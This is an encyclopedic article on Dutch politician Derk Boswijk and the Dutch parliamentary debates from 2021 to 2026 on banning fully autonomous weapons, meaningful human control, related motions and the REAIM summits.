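# Derk Boswijk on military AI and autonomous weapons

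## Derk Boswijk and the Dutch debate on autonomous weapons

Derk Boswijk (born 1989) is a Dutch politician of the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA) who has been State Secretary for Defence since 23 February 2026. Before that he spent almost five years in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, where he spoke for his party on defence. During his first years there, Dutch policy changed on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person directing each step. In 2021 the cabinet held that existing law already ruled out the most far-reaching of these weapons and saw little point in asking for new rules, but by mid-2022 it wanted an explicit ban.

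Boswijk sat on the provincial council of Utrecht from 2015 to 2021 and became an army reserve officer in 2020. On 31 March 2021 he entered the Tweede Kamer, where he at first also handled farm policy. He also joined the Dutch delegation to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. He was re-elected in 2023 and 2025. The CDA belonged to the governing coalition during the debates of 2021 and 2022, so Boswijk was questioning ministers his own party supported. From January 2022 they included the CDA's leader, Wopke Hoekstra, as foreign minister.

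A royal decree, the Dutch government's *Besluit houdende benoeming van D.G. Boswijk tot Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), appointed him State Secretary for Defence. According to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence, he succeeded Gijs Tuinman and serves in the Jetten government alongside the Minister of Defence, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius. The Dutch government's English profile page, *Derk Boswijk*, gives his title as "Minister for Arms Procurement and Personnel" and lists the supply of materiel, cooperation with the defence industry, and IT and innovation among his tasks.

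### From questioner to state secretary

A Dutch member of parliament who wants to influence government policy can begin with written questions, which the minister answers in writing. Boswijk submitted five questions on autonomous weapons on 19 November 2021. Henk Kamp, then Minister of Defence, replied three weeks later, also on behalf of the foreign minister (Boswijk and Kamp, 2021, *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie*).

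In a committee debate, members question ministers in person about letters that the ministers have sent to parliament. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), the record of a debate on autonomous weapons on 5 October 2022, lists four members and two ministers. The chair gave each member five minutes instead of four because so few had come. Much of the argument took place in interruptions. When the debate is about a policy paper written by a member, that member defends it and the minister attends as an adviser, as in the debate of 13 December 2021 on a paper by Salima Belhaj of the liberal party D66.

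Members can also table a motion, a short text in which the Tweede Kamer asks the government to do something. Before the vote, the minister advises on it, for instance by leaving the judgement to the Kamer or by advising against. A motion that wins a majority carries political weight but is not legally binding. In April 2019, for example, eight parties, including the CDA, put forward a motion under the name of the member Sven Koopmans. It asked the government to press for a treaty or other binding rules on new potential weapons of mass destruction. Belhaj (2021) recounts in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* that the cabinet replied that September that it did not favour extra rules for new technologies merely with possible future weapons in mind. A ministerial letter on the motion's implementation was on the agenda of the October 2022 debate, more than three years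 later.

A state secretary is a junior minister who runs part of a ministry and answers to parliament for it. He has less freedom than a member of parliament and has to give up his own seat. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Vaststelling taak Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2025), the decree that set out Tuinman's tasks, requires the state secretary to work within the policy the minister sets. A state secretary advises on motions but cannot table them. He also takes over his predecessor's business. When Boswijk appeared before the defence committee on 10 June 2026, the agenda in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026) included letters from December 2025, two months before he took office. His statements up to February 2026 are therefore his own or his party's, while those he has made since commit the cabinet.

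### Meaningful human control

Dutch policy classifies autonomous weapons by a single test, whether they are under meaningful human control. People must control the effects of an attack on the target and its surroundings, and those effects must match what they intended. A fully autonomous weapon is not under such control. A partially autonomous weapon performs some tasks by itself, such as finding or engaging targets, while people keep meaningful control over its use.

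The test is based on international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. It requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. These duties fall on the people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack. If nobody has meaningful control over a weapon, nobody can make the judgements these duties require, and in the Dutch view the machine cannot make them instead.

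It is less obvious when a person has to be in control. In 2015 two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law, jointly defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets with pre-programmed characteristics after people have decided to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) explained that the cabinet considered such a weapon to be under meaningful human control, because people choose the target and the weapon, plan the attack and estimate the damage to civilians beforehand, and assess the effects afterwards. The advisers called this the "wider loop" of decision-making, and only a weapon outside it counted as fully autonomous.

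### Kamp's examples

Kamp explained these distinctions to the Tweede Kamer on 13 December 2021, using a series of weapons that leave less and less to people. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021) contains his full explanation.

He began with the cruise missile. An operator enters the coordinates of a specific target, such as a single building on an industrial estate, and presses a button. The missile then navigates automatically over hundreds of kilometres, but a person has chosen exactly what it will hit.

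The operators of the Goalkeeper, a gun system on Dutch frigates, and the Patriot, a land-based missile system, no longer pick individual targets. They set the system to shoot down incoming missiles as a class. Kamp justified this by the need for speed. Another member had mentioned missiles that fly at nine times the speed of sound, and nobody has time to deliberate when one of those approaches a ship.

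Kamp's last example was the Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that carries explosives. People assign it an area and a type of target. It flies back and forth until it detects the signal of a radar station, and then destroys the station. Kamp said there is meaningful human control if the Harpy reports the target and waits for a person to approve the strike. Its software can also make the decision without a person's approval, which he said makes it a fully autonomous weapon. He said there was "a very small step" between the two.

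Boswijk had other safeguards in mind besides approval at the last moment. Manufacturers can build a weapon so that it cannot work without a person. The armed forces can set procedures for its use, put a person at the end of the targeting process, and train soldiers never to hand the final decision to a system outside their control. He also wanted to keep partially autonomous weapons. If a radar installation had to be disabled, he preferred sending such a weapon under human control to sending a large group of infantry 200 kilometres to do it.

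Each example is clear, but together they do not establish a general rule. A Goalkeeper may also fire without anyone approving the particular shot, yet Kamp did not think it should be banned. The lack of approval therefore cannot be the only thing that makes the second version of the Harpy unacceptable. The two weapons also operate in different settings. A Goalkeeper defends one ship against missiles for a short time, whereas a Harpy searches for targets across an area where there may be civilians.

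The official advisers, the AIV and CAVV, also drew the line differently from Kamp. Their *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021) lists the Harpy as a partially autonomous weapon ("semi-autonomous" in the report), citing a French article and without separating the two ways of using it. The report also sets out a five-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person selects the targets and starts every attack. At the fourth, the weapon does both while supervised by someone who can call the attack off. At the fifth, the only level that counts as fully autonomous, the weapon attacks on the basis of goals set beforehand, "without further human involvement". A Harpy that nobody supervises after launch seems to belong at the fifth level, although by the reasoning of 2016 the people who chose its area and type of target might still be in the wider loop.

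In 2016 the cabinet maintained that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. If an unsupervised Harpy is such a weapon, as Kamp's account implies, a ban would cover a weapon that armies could already buy.

### From existing law to an explicit ban

The cabinet set out its initial position in a letter of 4 March 2016. Foreign minister Koenders and defence minister Hennis-Plasschaert rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance, because a state could not use them and still comply with international law. However, they did not conclude that a new prohibition was needed. In their view, meaningful human control followed from existing rules and practices, but there was no agreement on definitions.

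The ministers also opposed a moratorium, a temporary halt to development, for the reasons the advisers had given. Much of the knowledge involved has civilian as well as military uses, so it is hard to say what a state would have to stop. The advisers also expected autonomous weapons to stay under human control for at least the next ten years. The members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, decide by consensus, and only five of the 121 supported a moratorium. The ministers did agree to have the advice reviewed after five years.

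This was still the policy when Boswijk asked his questions. In written answers dated 10 December 2021, Kamp said that fully autonomous weapons were already "de facto" banned and that existing law was sufficient for the time being. He saw little use in calling for new instruments while countries disagreed about basic terms such as meaningful human control.

By then he had received the new advice. The AIV and CAVV had not changed their reading of the law since 2015, but many more states and armed groups were now working on weapons that use artificial intelligence. In 2015 they had thought it unlikely that any state would deliberately build a fully autonomous weapon in the coming decades. Now they urged the government to seek an explicit ban, for example in an additional protocol to the CCW. They argued that existing law already implied this prohibition.

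AIV and CAVV recommended both investing in partially autonomous weapons and regulating them. They argued that the Netherlands needed such weapons, partly because no human can react in time to a hypersonic missile, but that the rules for developing, buying and using them had to become more specific. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), the summary of their advice, states that the person who decides on an attack must at least understand the information that the system processes and the context in which it will operate. The advisers also raised the possibility of strict liability, under which a state would be liable for the damage its weapon caused even if the state had not been careless.

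Kamp told the Tweede Kamer on 13 December that the cabinet would respond within three months, and predicted that it would refine its existing position. The response took six months and came from a new cabinet. On 17 June 2022 Hoekstra and Defence Minister Ollongren (2022) accepted the recommendation of a ban "in full". They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted existing law clarified but were not ready to embrace a prohibition. It would now contribute to international efforts for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for more specific rules on the use of autonomous weapons in general. In the same letter they announced an international conference on military AI, which became the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023.

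The ministers attached conditions. The definition must not be so broad that it covered the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, nor so narrow that the ban had no practical effect. All states actively developing autonomous weapons should join. The Dutch armed forces also had to remain free to research fully autonomous weapons, since an opponent might use them.

Hoekstra and Ollongren adopted the advisers' criteria for partially autonomous weapons as a good basis for regulation: the nature of the target, how long the weapon is in use, the size of the area, the circumstances, and how well people and machines work together. These criteria partly clarify what Kamp's examples had left open. The ministers wrote that a missile coming in over the open sea requires a different degree of control than chaotic fighting in a densely populated area. For that reason, they declined to endorse any specific definition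 of meaningful human control.

The change was small in law, because the cabinet considered the same weapons unlawful before and after. To that extent, Kamp was right to predict a refinement. The diplomatic change was considerable, since the Netherlands now asked for a prohibition that it had thought unnecessary in 2016 and premature in December 2021. But the ban depended on a concept that the cabinet preferred not to define precisely, so two governments could both support it while disagreeing about whether it covered the Harpy. Speaking for the CDA in October 2022, Boswijk stressed the difference from Kamp's position. He said Kamp had still been reticent, whereas the cabinet would now work internationally for a ban and for more concrete rules.

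## The 2021 debate on banning fully autonomous weapons

Boswijk submitted five written questions on 19 November 2021, three and a half weeks before the members of the CCW met in Geneva to review the convention. He first asked Kamp whether stopping the development, use and spread of fully autonomous weapons was in the interest of Dutch security. Two questions concerned the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in May had called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Boswijk asked whether Kamp had read its position paper and whether he agreed that states needed such rules to clarify existing law. He also asked when the AIV and CAVV would deliver their new advice, and whether they could speed it up so that it could be considered at the conference. Finally, he asked whether the Netherlands could at least argue in Geneva for opening formal negotiations, since the technology was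 developing so fast and international rules take time to come into force.

Kamp replied on 10 December, the Friday before the conference. The minister gave no direct yes or no to the first question. He repeated that such weapons were already unlawful, and wrote that the cabinet served Dutch security by seeking a shared interpretation of existing law. He answered the questions about new rules and formal negotiations together, arguing that form should follow content and that agreement on the key terms therefore had to come first. The advisers had delivered their report two days earlier, and Kamp wrote that the cabinet would reconsider its position in light of the report and the Red Cross's appeal, but that the Netherlands would keep to its existing position in Geneva.

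Van Ginneken, who spoke for D66 in the debate three days later, thought Kamp had the order wrong, because states could settle the definitions while they negotiated. Kamp answered that government experts had already talked for eight years without agreeing on them. Those experts were not negotiating a treaty, though, so their failure is weak evidence of what formal negotiations would achieve. Kamp's stronger argument was that a treaty within the CCW required consensus, and India, China, Russia and the United States did not want one.

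### Belhaj's proposals

Belhaj's policy paper, published in May 2021, contains six proposals, two of which dominated the debate. The first was a treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and ban fully autonomous ones. The fourth was that the Dutch government should not invest in or support the development of fully autonomous weapons at home, in the EU or in NATO, and should actively try to prevent such investment.

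The cabinet had responded in June. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021) divided the countries in the Geneva talks into three groups. About thirty, including Austria and Pakistan, wanted a new ban. A few, such as Russia, wanted neither further measures nor further talks. The Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden belonged to a large middle group that considered existing law sufficient for the time being but wanted more guidance on how to apply it.

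Kamp (2021), in *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*, advised the Kamer on 7 December to postpone the debate until it could consider the new advice and the outcome of the conference. The committee still held the debate on 13 December, the day the conference opened. Boswijk, speaking for the CDA, called the advice clear and said Belhaj's paper made roughly the same argument. His doubts were about the fourth proposal.

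### Too fast for a human decision

Boswijk argued that autonomous weapons might be necessary to keep the Netherlands safe. Citing Jan Broeks, a retired lieutenant general who had chaired the advisers' committee on the subject, he said that only automated weapons could react quickly enough to stop the hypersonic missiles that Russia was developing. A cyberattack might leave a fraction of a second to respond, and only autonomous software could act in that time. In such cases, Boswijk said, human intervention was undesirable and perhaps impossible. Jeroen van Wijngaarden of the liberal VVD went further and suggested that a fully autonomous weapon might be the only defence against a missile flying at nine times the speed of sound.

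A week earlier, Belhaj (2021) had been asked in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* whether the best-known example, a Goalkeeper in autonomous mode, was a fully autonomous weapon that states should ban. She answered that it was not, and that what mattered was how people used the weapon and whether they could predict and control its effects by limiting the time, the area and the targets. In the debate, she herself said that partially autonomous weapons have advantages, as they can keep soldiers out of danger, process information faster and sometimes attack more precisely than a person can.

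Belhaj did not want to ban the systems that Boswijk's argument required. Under the Dutch definition, the Goalkeeper and the Patriot are partially autonomous, because people decide beforehand where the system operates and what it may shoot at. Belhaj gave two examples of what a ban would cover: weapons that nobody can limit in time or place, and weapons that use machine learning to take actions no person has approved. Kamp's unsupervised Harpy would be a third. AIV/CAVV's *Autonome wapensystemen* (2021) likewise treats speed as a reason to have partially autonomous weapons, not fully autonomous ones.

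Loose terms contributed to the misunderstanding. Boswijk quoted a proposal about fully autonomous weapons and then defended "autonomous weapons". In Belhaj's paper, "autonomous" on its own meant what the advisers called partially autonomous, and she conceded in the debate that the advisers' terms were clearer.

The speed argument is a useful warning about how to word a ban. On the advisers' five-level scale, a weapon stays at the fourth level as long as a supervisor can call off the attack. No supervisor could do that in time when the target is a hypersonic missile. The Goalkeeper and the Patriot both have an automatic mode, according to *Onbemand onbekend onbegrepen onbemind*, a column from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. If diplomats applied the scale literally, they might place a Goalkeeper in that mode at the fifth level and ban it. Belhaj avoided this result by looking at the limits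 people set in advance rather than at their chance to intervene.

Neither Belhaj nor Kamp returned to the cyberattacks. The AIV/CAVV limited their advice to lethal weapons, so a ban based on it would not affect software that only blocks an intrusion.

### Defensive and offensive weapons

Boswijk asked whether the rules should distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. Belhaj at first suggested that human control was essential for offensive weapons but perhaps not for defensive ones. When Boswijk repeated this back, she said yes, but asked for time to make sure she had it right. After Kamp had spoken, she said instead that the distinction did not matter as long as states agreed on meaningful human control.

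Her second answer fits the Dutch test better, as her own examples show. The SGR-A1, a South Korean guard robot with a machine gun, is stationed on the border with North Korea. It is defensive, but it worried Belhaj more than the Goalkeeper did because an army might leave it running for longer and in a less orderly area. A cruise missile is offensive, yet a person chooses exactly what it will hit. Boswijk's distinction works for the Goalkeeper mainly because it also fires at a narrow class of targets in a limited space.

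### The arms industry

Boswijk also argued that Western countries needed a sound arms industry of their own, because they should not become dependent on countries outside the West if they wanted to influence how weapons developed and set ethical limits. He said that banks and pension funds were investing in the Dutch and European defence industry less often because they feared for their reputation, and that European banking rules made the problem worse.

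Belhaj agreed, but said the Netherlands still had to decide what it wanted and make agreements with other countries. Kamp said more emphatically that Western countries would only weaken themselves if they gave up certain weapons while an opponent ignored the agreement. But he repeated that the Netherlands did not want to use fully autonomous weapons.

Belhaj's fourth proposal probably would not have done the industry much harm. In her written answers, she expected Dutch companies to remain involved in autonomous weapons in general and did not think any European country wanted to build fully autonomous ones. She added that the German industry federation BDI supported a treaty and that the Dutch bank ABN AMRO did not want to invest in fully autonomous weapons. In her paper, she also accepted part of Boswijk's reasoning. She wanted an international agreement partly because she thought restrictions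 in the Netherlands alone would only move orders and jobs to neighbouring countries.

Read strictly, the fourth proposal could have ruled out funding for research on fully autonomous weapons. When the cabinet accepted the ban in 2022, it kept the freedom to fund such research.

### The lesson of cluster munitions

Boswijk said his point about industry came from his view of the treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area. He said between 100 and 150 countries had joined it, but not the ones that made and used the weapons. He called such a treaty "very nice" but said it did not change much. He described the Netherlands as one of the leaders in AI and thought it might have more ethical influence in the long run by using its knowledge of AI in its defence industry.

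In the debate Belhaj replied only that she understood and agreed. In her written answers, however, she countered that the treaties on cluster munitions and landmines work even though some countries stayed out, because they attach a stigma to the weapons that also affects those countries. She gave no figures for this effect. In her paper she added that the law of war arguably already prohibited these weapons, since they do not distinguish between civilians and soldiers, but armies used them on a large scale for decades until states agreed on an explicit ban. This counts against Kamp's position more than Boswijk's, because Kamp relied on the existing prohibition.

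The disagreement also depends on where states negotiate. The main military powers take part in the CCW, but each can block a decision because decisions require consensus. *Policy brief autonome wapens* (2023), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty, attributes the slow progress partly to this rule and to Russia and the United States, which had delayed or blocked concrete steps. Willing states can move faster outside the CCW, but with the drawback Boswijk described. Belhaj wanted to try the CCW first and, if that failed within a year, start another process with like-minded countries. Boswijk's objection applies mainly to that second route.

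Belhaj and Kamp also disagreed about how isolated the Dutch position was. Belhaj said that a majority of countries, including NATO members such as Germany, Belgium and Norway, wanted a treaty combining bans with regulation, and that the Netherlands belonged to a small minority that saw no need for one. Kamp said the Netherlands was in a very large group between supporters and opponents.

### Control built into software

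Boswijk's last argument was about research at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied science. He had read in the newspaper NRC that TNO was working on a model in which people build meaningful human control into software beforehand, using algorithms that reflect society's ethical values. He acknowledged that this was not easy, but asked whether the Netherlands should not encourage such research "alongside our efforts for a treaty" and perhaps set the standard in this field.

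Kamp said the government supported TNO's work. The cabinet had reported in June that the Ministry of Defence was paying TNO to study how people and machines can work together, with a focus on human control and transparent decisions.

Belhaj did not discuss TNO again, but in her written answers she rejected delegating the use of force to a machine as fundamentally unacceptable, however far the technology advanced. On that view, such software may help a person to judge an attack but cannot make the judgement itself, even if its designers have given it the right values. Boswijk did not say whether he thought values programmed in advance could ever replace a person's decision at the time of the attack.

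### Five motions

In his closing remarks, Boswijk said that the CDA did not want to put the Dutch armed forces at a disadvantage, but always wanted to keep ethical limits and the human dimension in view. He tabled no motion of his own but co-signed both of Van Wijngaarden's, together with members of three other parties or groups on the right. Van Ginneken tabled three motions with Belhaj and members of the Labour Party and the Socialist Party.

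| Motion | Request to the cabinet | Kamp's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 6 (Van Ginneken) | Argue in Geneva for a protocol or treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and seek binding rules on partially autonomous ones | Against | Held over |
| No. 7 (Van Ginneken) | Call on other states to review the legality of new weapons | Against | Held over |
| No. 8 (Van Ginneken) | Address partially autonomous weapons in letters to parliament about military missions | Left to the Kamer | Held over |
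| No. 9 (Van Wijngaarden, Boswijk) | Take no new positions on autonomous weapons before responding to the new advice and debating it with the Kamer | Left to the Kamer | Rejected |
| No. 10 (Van Wijngaarden, Boswijk) | Work closely with NATO allies on legal positions and military research | Left to the Kamer | Adopted |

Van Ginneken had wanted a vote on her motions the next day because the conference was under way. On 14 December she asked to postpone them, so the Kamer did not vote that week on whether the Netherlands should seek a ban. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Initiatiefnota-Belhaj over autonome wapensystemen* records that the CDA voted for both motions Boswijk had signed. The far-right PVV supported no. 10 but not no. 9. Kamp had welcomed the call for cooperation within NATO but warned that agreement there would not be easy, because the United States took a different view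 from several allies, including the Netherlands.

### Urgency and delay

Motion no. 9 is hard to reconcile with Boswijk's last question in November, which suggested that the Netherlands argue in Geneva for formal negotiations. That would have been a new position, and the motion would have ruled it out until well after the conference ended on 17 December. At the start of the debate, he had already asked whether the new advice would count towards the Dutch position in Geneva.

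His explanation was that the decision was being rushed. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, he told Belhaj that he would have preferred to hold the debate two or three months earlier, but that the committee had decided only the previous Thursday to hold it that Monday, and he was now expected to have an opinion on a fundamental matter. He first wanted to hear from the cabinet, where people worked on the subject all day. He had also complained that the advice arrived at the last moment, although the government had requested it in June 2020 and asked to receive it well before the conference. Kamp admitted that he was right.

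This explanation makes the two positions more compatible than they appear. Asking a question does not commit a member to a policy, and in November Boswijk had already asked for the advice to come before the conference. The motion kept that order and added a cabinet response and a debate.

Belhaj replied that the Kamer could separate the two issues. She said the rules for partially autonomous weapons needed more discussion, but the Netherlands could support the ban that week because the advisers had thought about it for years and everyone agreed on its substance. This is a good answer to the complaint about haste, since Kamp also rejected fully autonomous weapons. But motion no. 6 combined the ban with binding rules on partially autonomous weapons, the subject on which Belhaj accepted that members needed time.

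The rejection of motion no. 9 made little difference in Geneva, because Kamp had already decided to keep to the existing position there. It might have mattered later, because the motion would have required the cabinet to debate its response with the Kamer before taking up a ban. The cabinet accepted a ban in June 2022, but that debate did not take place until October.

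## The 2022 treaty debate and the REAIM summits

On 5 October 2022 the committees for defence and foreign affairs questioned Hoekstra and Ollongren about the ban the cabinet had accepted in June. Besides Boswijk, the members were Belhaj for D66, Jasper van Dijk for the Socialist Party (SP), who also spoke for the Labour Party, and Valstar of the VVD, who chaired the meeting. They argued more about which countries had to join a treaty before the Netherlands did than about whether fully autonomous weapons were acceptable. Van Dijk and Belhaj were willing to start with a group of like-minded states, while Boswijk and Valstar wanted NATO countries to move together.

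### Boswijk's argument

Boswijk began with the war in Ukraine. People there bought consumer drones through crowdfunding, adapted them slightly and used them to bomb Russian trenches. They streamed the footage to raise money for more drones. He said that the country with the best technology had often won wars, but advanced technology was now so easy to obtain that drug gangs and terrorist organisations were catching up with states. He called this an enormous risk. The drones in his example had human pilots, so the example shows how easily the hardware spreads rather than how autonomous it has become. Belhaj had just described a more advanced stage, in which a swarm of twenty drones identifies and selects targets by itself, and said that this was already happening.

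He then granted that renouncing autonomous weapons might be ethical, but asked how ethical it was to leave a country exposed while others invested in them, or to send soldiers into battle when an autonomous system could go instead. The point about soldiers supports unmanned weapons in general, since a remotely controlled drone also keeps its operator out of danger. It supports fully autonomous weapons only where no human-controlled system can do the same job.

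Boswijk also doubted that other countries would keep their promises. He cited the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and said it collapsed because one party did not comply. If that happened to a treaty on autonomous weapons while Western countries were being "more Catholic than the pope", he said, the consequences could be disastrous, and worse than with landmines or cluster munitions.

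The comparison is stronger in one respect than Boswijk made it. INF inspectors could count missiles and watch them being destroyed, whereas in Kamp's account only a software setting separates an acceptable Harpy from a fully autonomous one. An army could change that setting without anyone noticing. But a country that already owned good partially autonomous weapons could also respond quickly if an opponent broke the treaty.

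Boswijk had become more pessimistic about Dutch influence. In December 2021 he had thought the Netherlands might set the standard for building human control into software. Now he said that whoever leads in a technology sets its standards, as Europe once did with mobile phones, and that China had probably taken over that role in this field.

Boswijk agreed that regulation was needed and said he was not opposed to a treaty in advance, but he wanted the Netherlands to take a definitive step, or sign anything, only together with NATO. He did not explain how many allies had to agree. If every ally had to take part, the United States could keep the Netherlands out of a treaty by staying out itself. But his remark that the Netherlands should not go ahead while the rest of NATO dropped out suggests that the support of most allies might be enough.

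### Arms races and landmines

Belhaj replied that Boswijk was describing an arms race. She said countries that led in a technology while working for treaties had often persuaded others to join. In her view, the West would lose a contest over Chinese norms and could win only by keeping to its own and gathering as many countries as possible behind them. In response to his condition that NATO move together, she suggested that the Netherlands could take the lead within NATO, using the conference on military AI to do so. Boswijk did not reject this, but answered that a country could set the norm on paper and still be very vulnerable if a conflict escalated, for example with China.

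Van Dijk asked whether Boswijk would also want to leave the treaties on cluster munitions, landmines and nuclear weapons if another country wanted to use those weapons. Boswijk said no. That answer is hard to reconcile with his NATO condition. The Netherlands has joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States has joined neither. If the Dutch government had insisted on acting only with all its allies, it would have stayed out of both. Boswijk's claim that a broken treaty would do more harm in the case of autonomous weapons could justify a stricter condition for this one treaty, but it depends on a forecast of how decisive the weapons will be.

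Van Dijk wanted the Netherlands to take the initiative with countries such as Belgium, Switzerland, Brazil and Mexico. Boswijk said he attached less weight to Switzerland because it was not in NATO. Valstar was more sceptical, saying that very few NATO or EU countries were in the coalition for a ban. He added that the Netherlands could not forbid weapons out of supposed moral superiority and then expect the Americans to use them in its defence.

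### Fixed and mobile weapons

In reply to Van Dijk, Boswijk suggested treating weapons differently depending on where they are deployed. People tended to imagine a kind of half Terminator, he said, and everyone would object if Russia sent one into Ukraine. He felt differently about a country like Israel defending itself against a swarm of drones, because the targets would be too many and too fast for people to stop without help. He could imagine allowing certain types of autonomous weapons for air defence at fixed sites or on ships, with other agreements for more mobile weapons.

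This replaced the distinction between defensive and offensive weapons that he had asked about in 2021. He now said he had always rather disliked that distinction, because whether a weapon is defensive depends on how an army uses it. But he still used it a few minutes later, when he said he wanted to keep his hands free, particularly on defensive autonomous weapons.

Diplomats can tell whether a weapon is mobile more easily than they can judge what an army intends to do with it. A stationary weapon also covers a known area, so its users can find out beforehand whether civilians are likely to be there. But classifying weapons by mobility would put some in the wrong category. Patriot launchers, which Boswijk presumably wanted to keep, travel on trucks, while the South Korean guard robot that had worried Belhaj is stationary but shoots at people. The criteria the cabinet had adopted in June,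 such as the nature of the target and the size of the area, address the same concern more directly.

Ollongren did not think air defence needed an exception. She said the Goalkeeper was already under human control, partly because people can stop it. She agreed with Boswijk that air defence showed the value of partially autonomous systems, and added clearing sea mines as another example.

She also described advice from her ministry's committee on loitering munitions, the class of weapon that includes the Harpy. The committee distinguished three types. The first attacks only when a person gives the order. The second selects and attacks targets according to pre-programmed parameters, but a person may still be able to stop it. The third also selects and attacks targets this way, but a person cannot stop it. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, the committee had fewer legal and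 ethical objections to the first type than to the other two. Ollongren said only that she would take the advice into account.

The advice gives Boswijk's distinction some support. Ollongren counted the ability to stop a Goalkeeper as part of human control over it, but the committee objected more to a loitering munition that a person could stop than to one that needed an order to attack. The difference makes sense if it matters how large an area the weapon searches and what else it might find there.

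### Hoekstra on allies and verification

Hoekstra considered the choice between NATO and the UN "almost theoretical", because largely the same countries were involved. In the UN, the Netherlands worked mostly with France, Germany, Spain and Finland, and he later added Norway, Sweden and Italy. Finland and Sweden were then still waiting to join NATO. The overlap answered only part of Boswijk and Valstar's objection, because his list did not include the United States, the ally whose absence would matter most to them.

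Hoekstra set a stricter condition on verification than Boswijk had. He said a ban made sense only if nearly every country supported it and if states could check and enforce it in practice. That would require Russia and China to take part, not just NATO. He also shared Boswijk's concern about defence and compared the issue to nuclear weapons. The cabinet wanted a world without nuclear weapons, but he was almost certain that other countries would have blackmailed NATO if it had had none.

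Belhaj objected that the CCW had had years to produce results and had shown it could not. She asked whether the minister was changing the cabinet's position. Hoekstra denied this and said the Netherlands still had a duty to try, despite the difficulty. He hoped the horrors of the war in Ukraine might make other countries more willing to talk. Still, there was little prospect of a ban in the near future, given the requirement that nearly every country join and the CCW's consensus rule.

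Hoekstra also rejected the Red Cross's proposal, which Van Dijk supported, that autonomous weapons should never target people. He thought the rules should follow the law of war's existing distinction between combatants and civilians.

Boswijk ended with a story about his great-grandfather. In a letter from 1914 or 1915, shortly after the First World War broke out, his great-grandfather wrote that aircraft were a sign the world was ending, because he had read in the Bible that people would fight in the air at the end of time. Boswijk said he was glad nobody had listened, because otherwise "the wrong countries" would have had aircraft and the West would not. He said he was not dismissing Belhaj's concerns and was satisfied that the ministers were weighing the interests carefully.

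The story is a good argument against giving up a whole technology, which Belhaj had not proposed. She reminded Valstar that the Netherlands produced partially autonomous weapons such as the Goalkeeper and was proud of them. Her proposal was more like a rule about what aircraft may attack, which states can accept without giving up their air forces.

### The motion of December 2022

Van Dijk was dissatisfied with the ministers' answers and asked for a short plenary debate, which took place on 22 December. He was the only member to speak. He and Alexander Hammelburg of D66 tabled a motion, *Motie van de leden Jasper van Dijk en Hammelburg* (2022). They cited the CCW's consensus rule as a problem and asked the government to work urgently with like-minded states for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, "if necessary outside the CCW".

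Hoekstra advised against the motion. The Tweede Kamer's *Autonome wapens*, the record of the debate, quotes him as saying that the cabinet first wanted to argue for regulation, and that banning "all" autonomous weapons was unwise and not achievable at that time. But the motion concerned only fully autonomous weapons, and the cabinet had accepted a ban on those in June. The motion added urgency and the possibility of leaving the CCW. In October Hoekstra had given reasons against leaving the CCW, but his answer in December was mainly about a ban on all autonomous weapons, which nobody had proposed.

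The motion, no. 58, failed the same day. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022) lists the parties that voted in favour, and the CDA is not among them. D66 supported the motion despite being in the coalition, and so did parties as far apart as GreenLeft and the radical-right Forum for Democracy. Based on the seats each party held at the time, the motion lost by 76 votes to 74, so the CDA's 14 votes would have been enough to pass it.

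The party's vote was consistent with what Boswijk had said in October. He most feared a treaty among willing states outside the CCW, because the Netherlands might then bind itself while important allies did not. The vote does not show that the CDA opposed every form of ban.

### The REAIM summits

In October, Van Dijk had also asked to put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the conference on military AI that the Netherlands was preparing. Belhaj called the conference the ideal moment to move towards a treaty. Hoekstra was sympathetic but made no promise. He said the programme was about the wider risks and opportunities of military AI, and the political part would probably last only a day. He warned that the conference would come nowhere near solving the problem. Boswijk welcomed the conference, but did not want the Netherlands to end up enthusiastic about a result that NATO rejected.

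The ministers agreed to send a letter before the summit about the Dutch aims. In it, Ollongren would report whether the government could also discuss partially autonomous weapons in its letters about military missions, as Van Ginneken had requested in one of her postponed motions in 2021. The official list of commitments wrongly dates the summit to 15 and 16 January 2023, although Hoekstra had correctly said mid-February.

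About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action, a non-binding text on the responsible use of military AI. Days later, Hammelburg (2023), in *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg*, questioned the ministers about the summit and about progress towards a ban on fully autonomous weapons. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which was also non-binding. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the summit's principles, and neither the United States nor China did.

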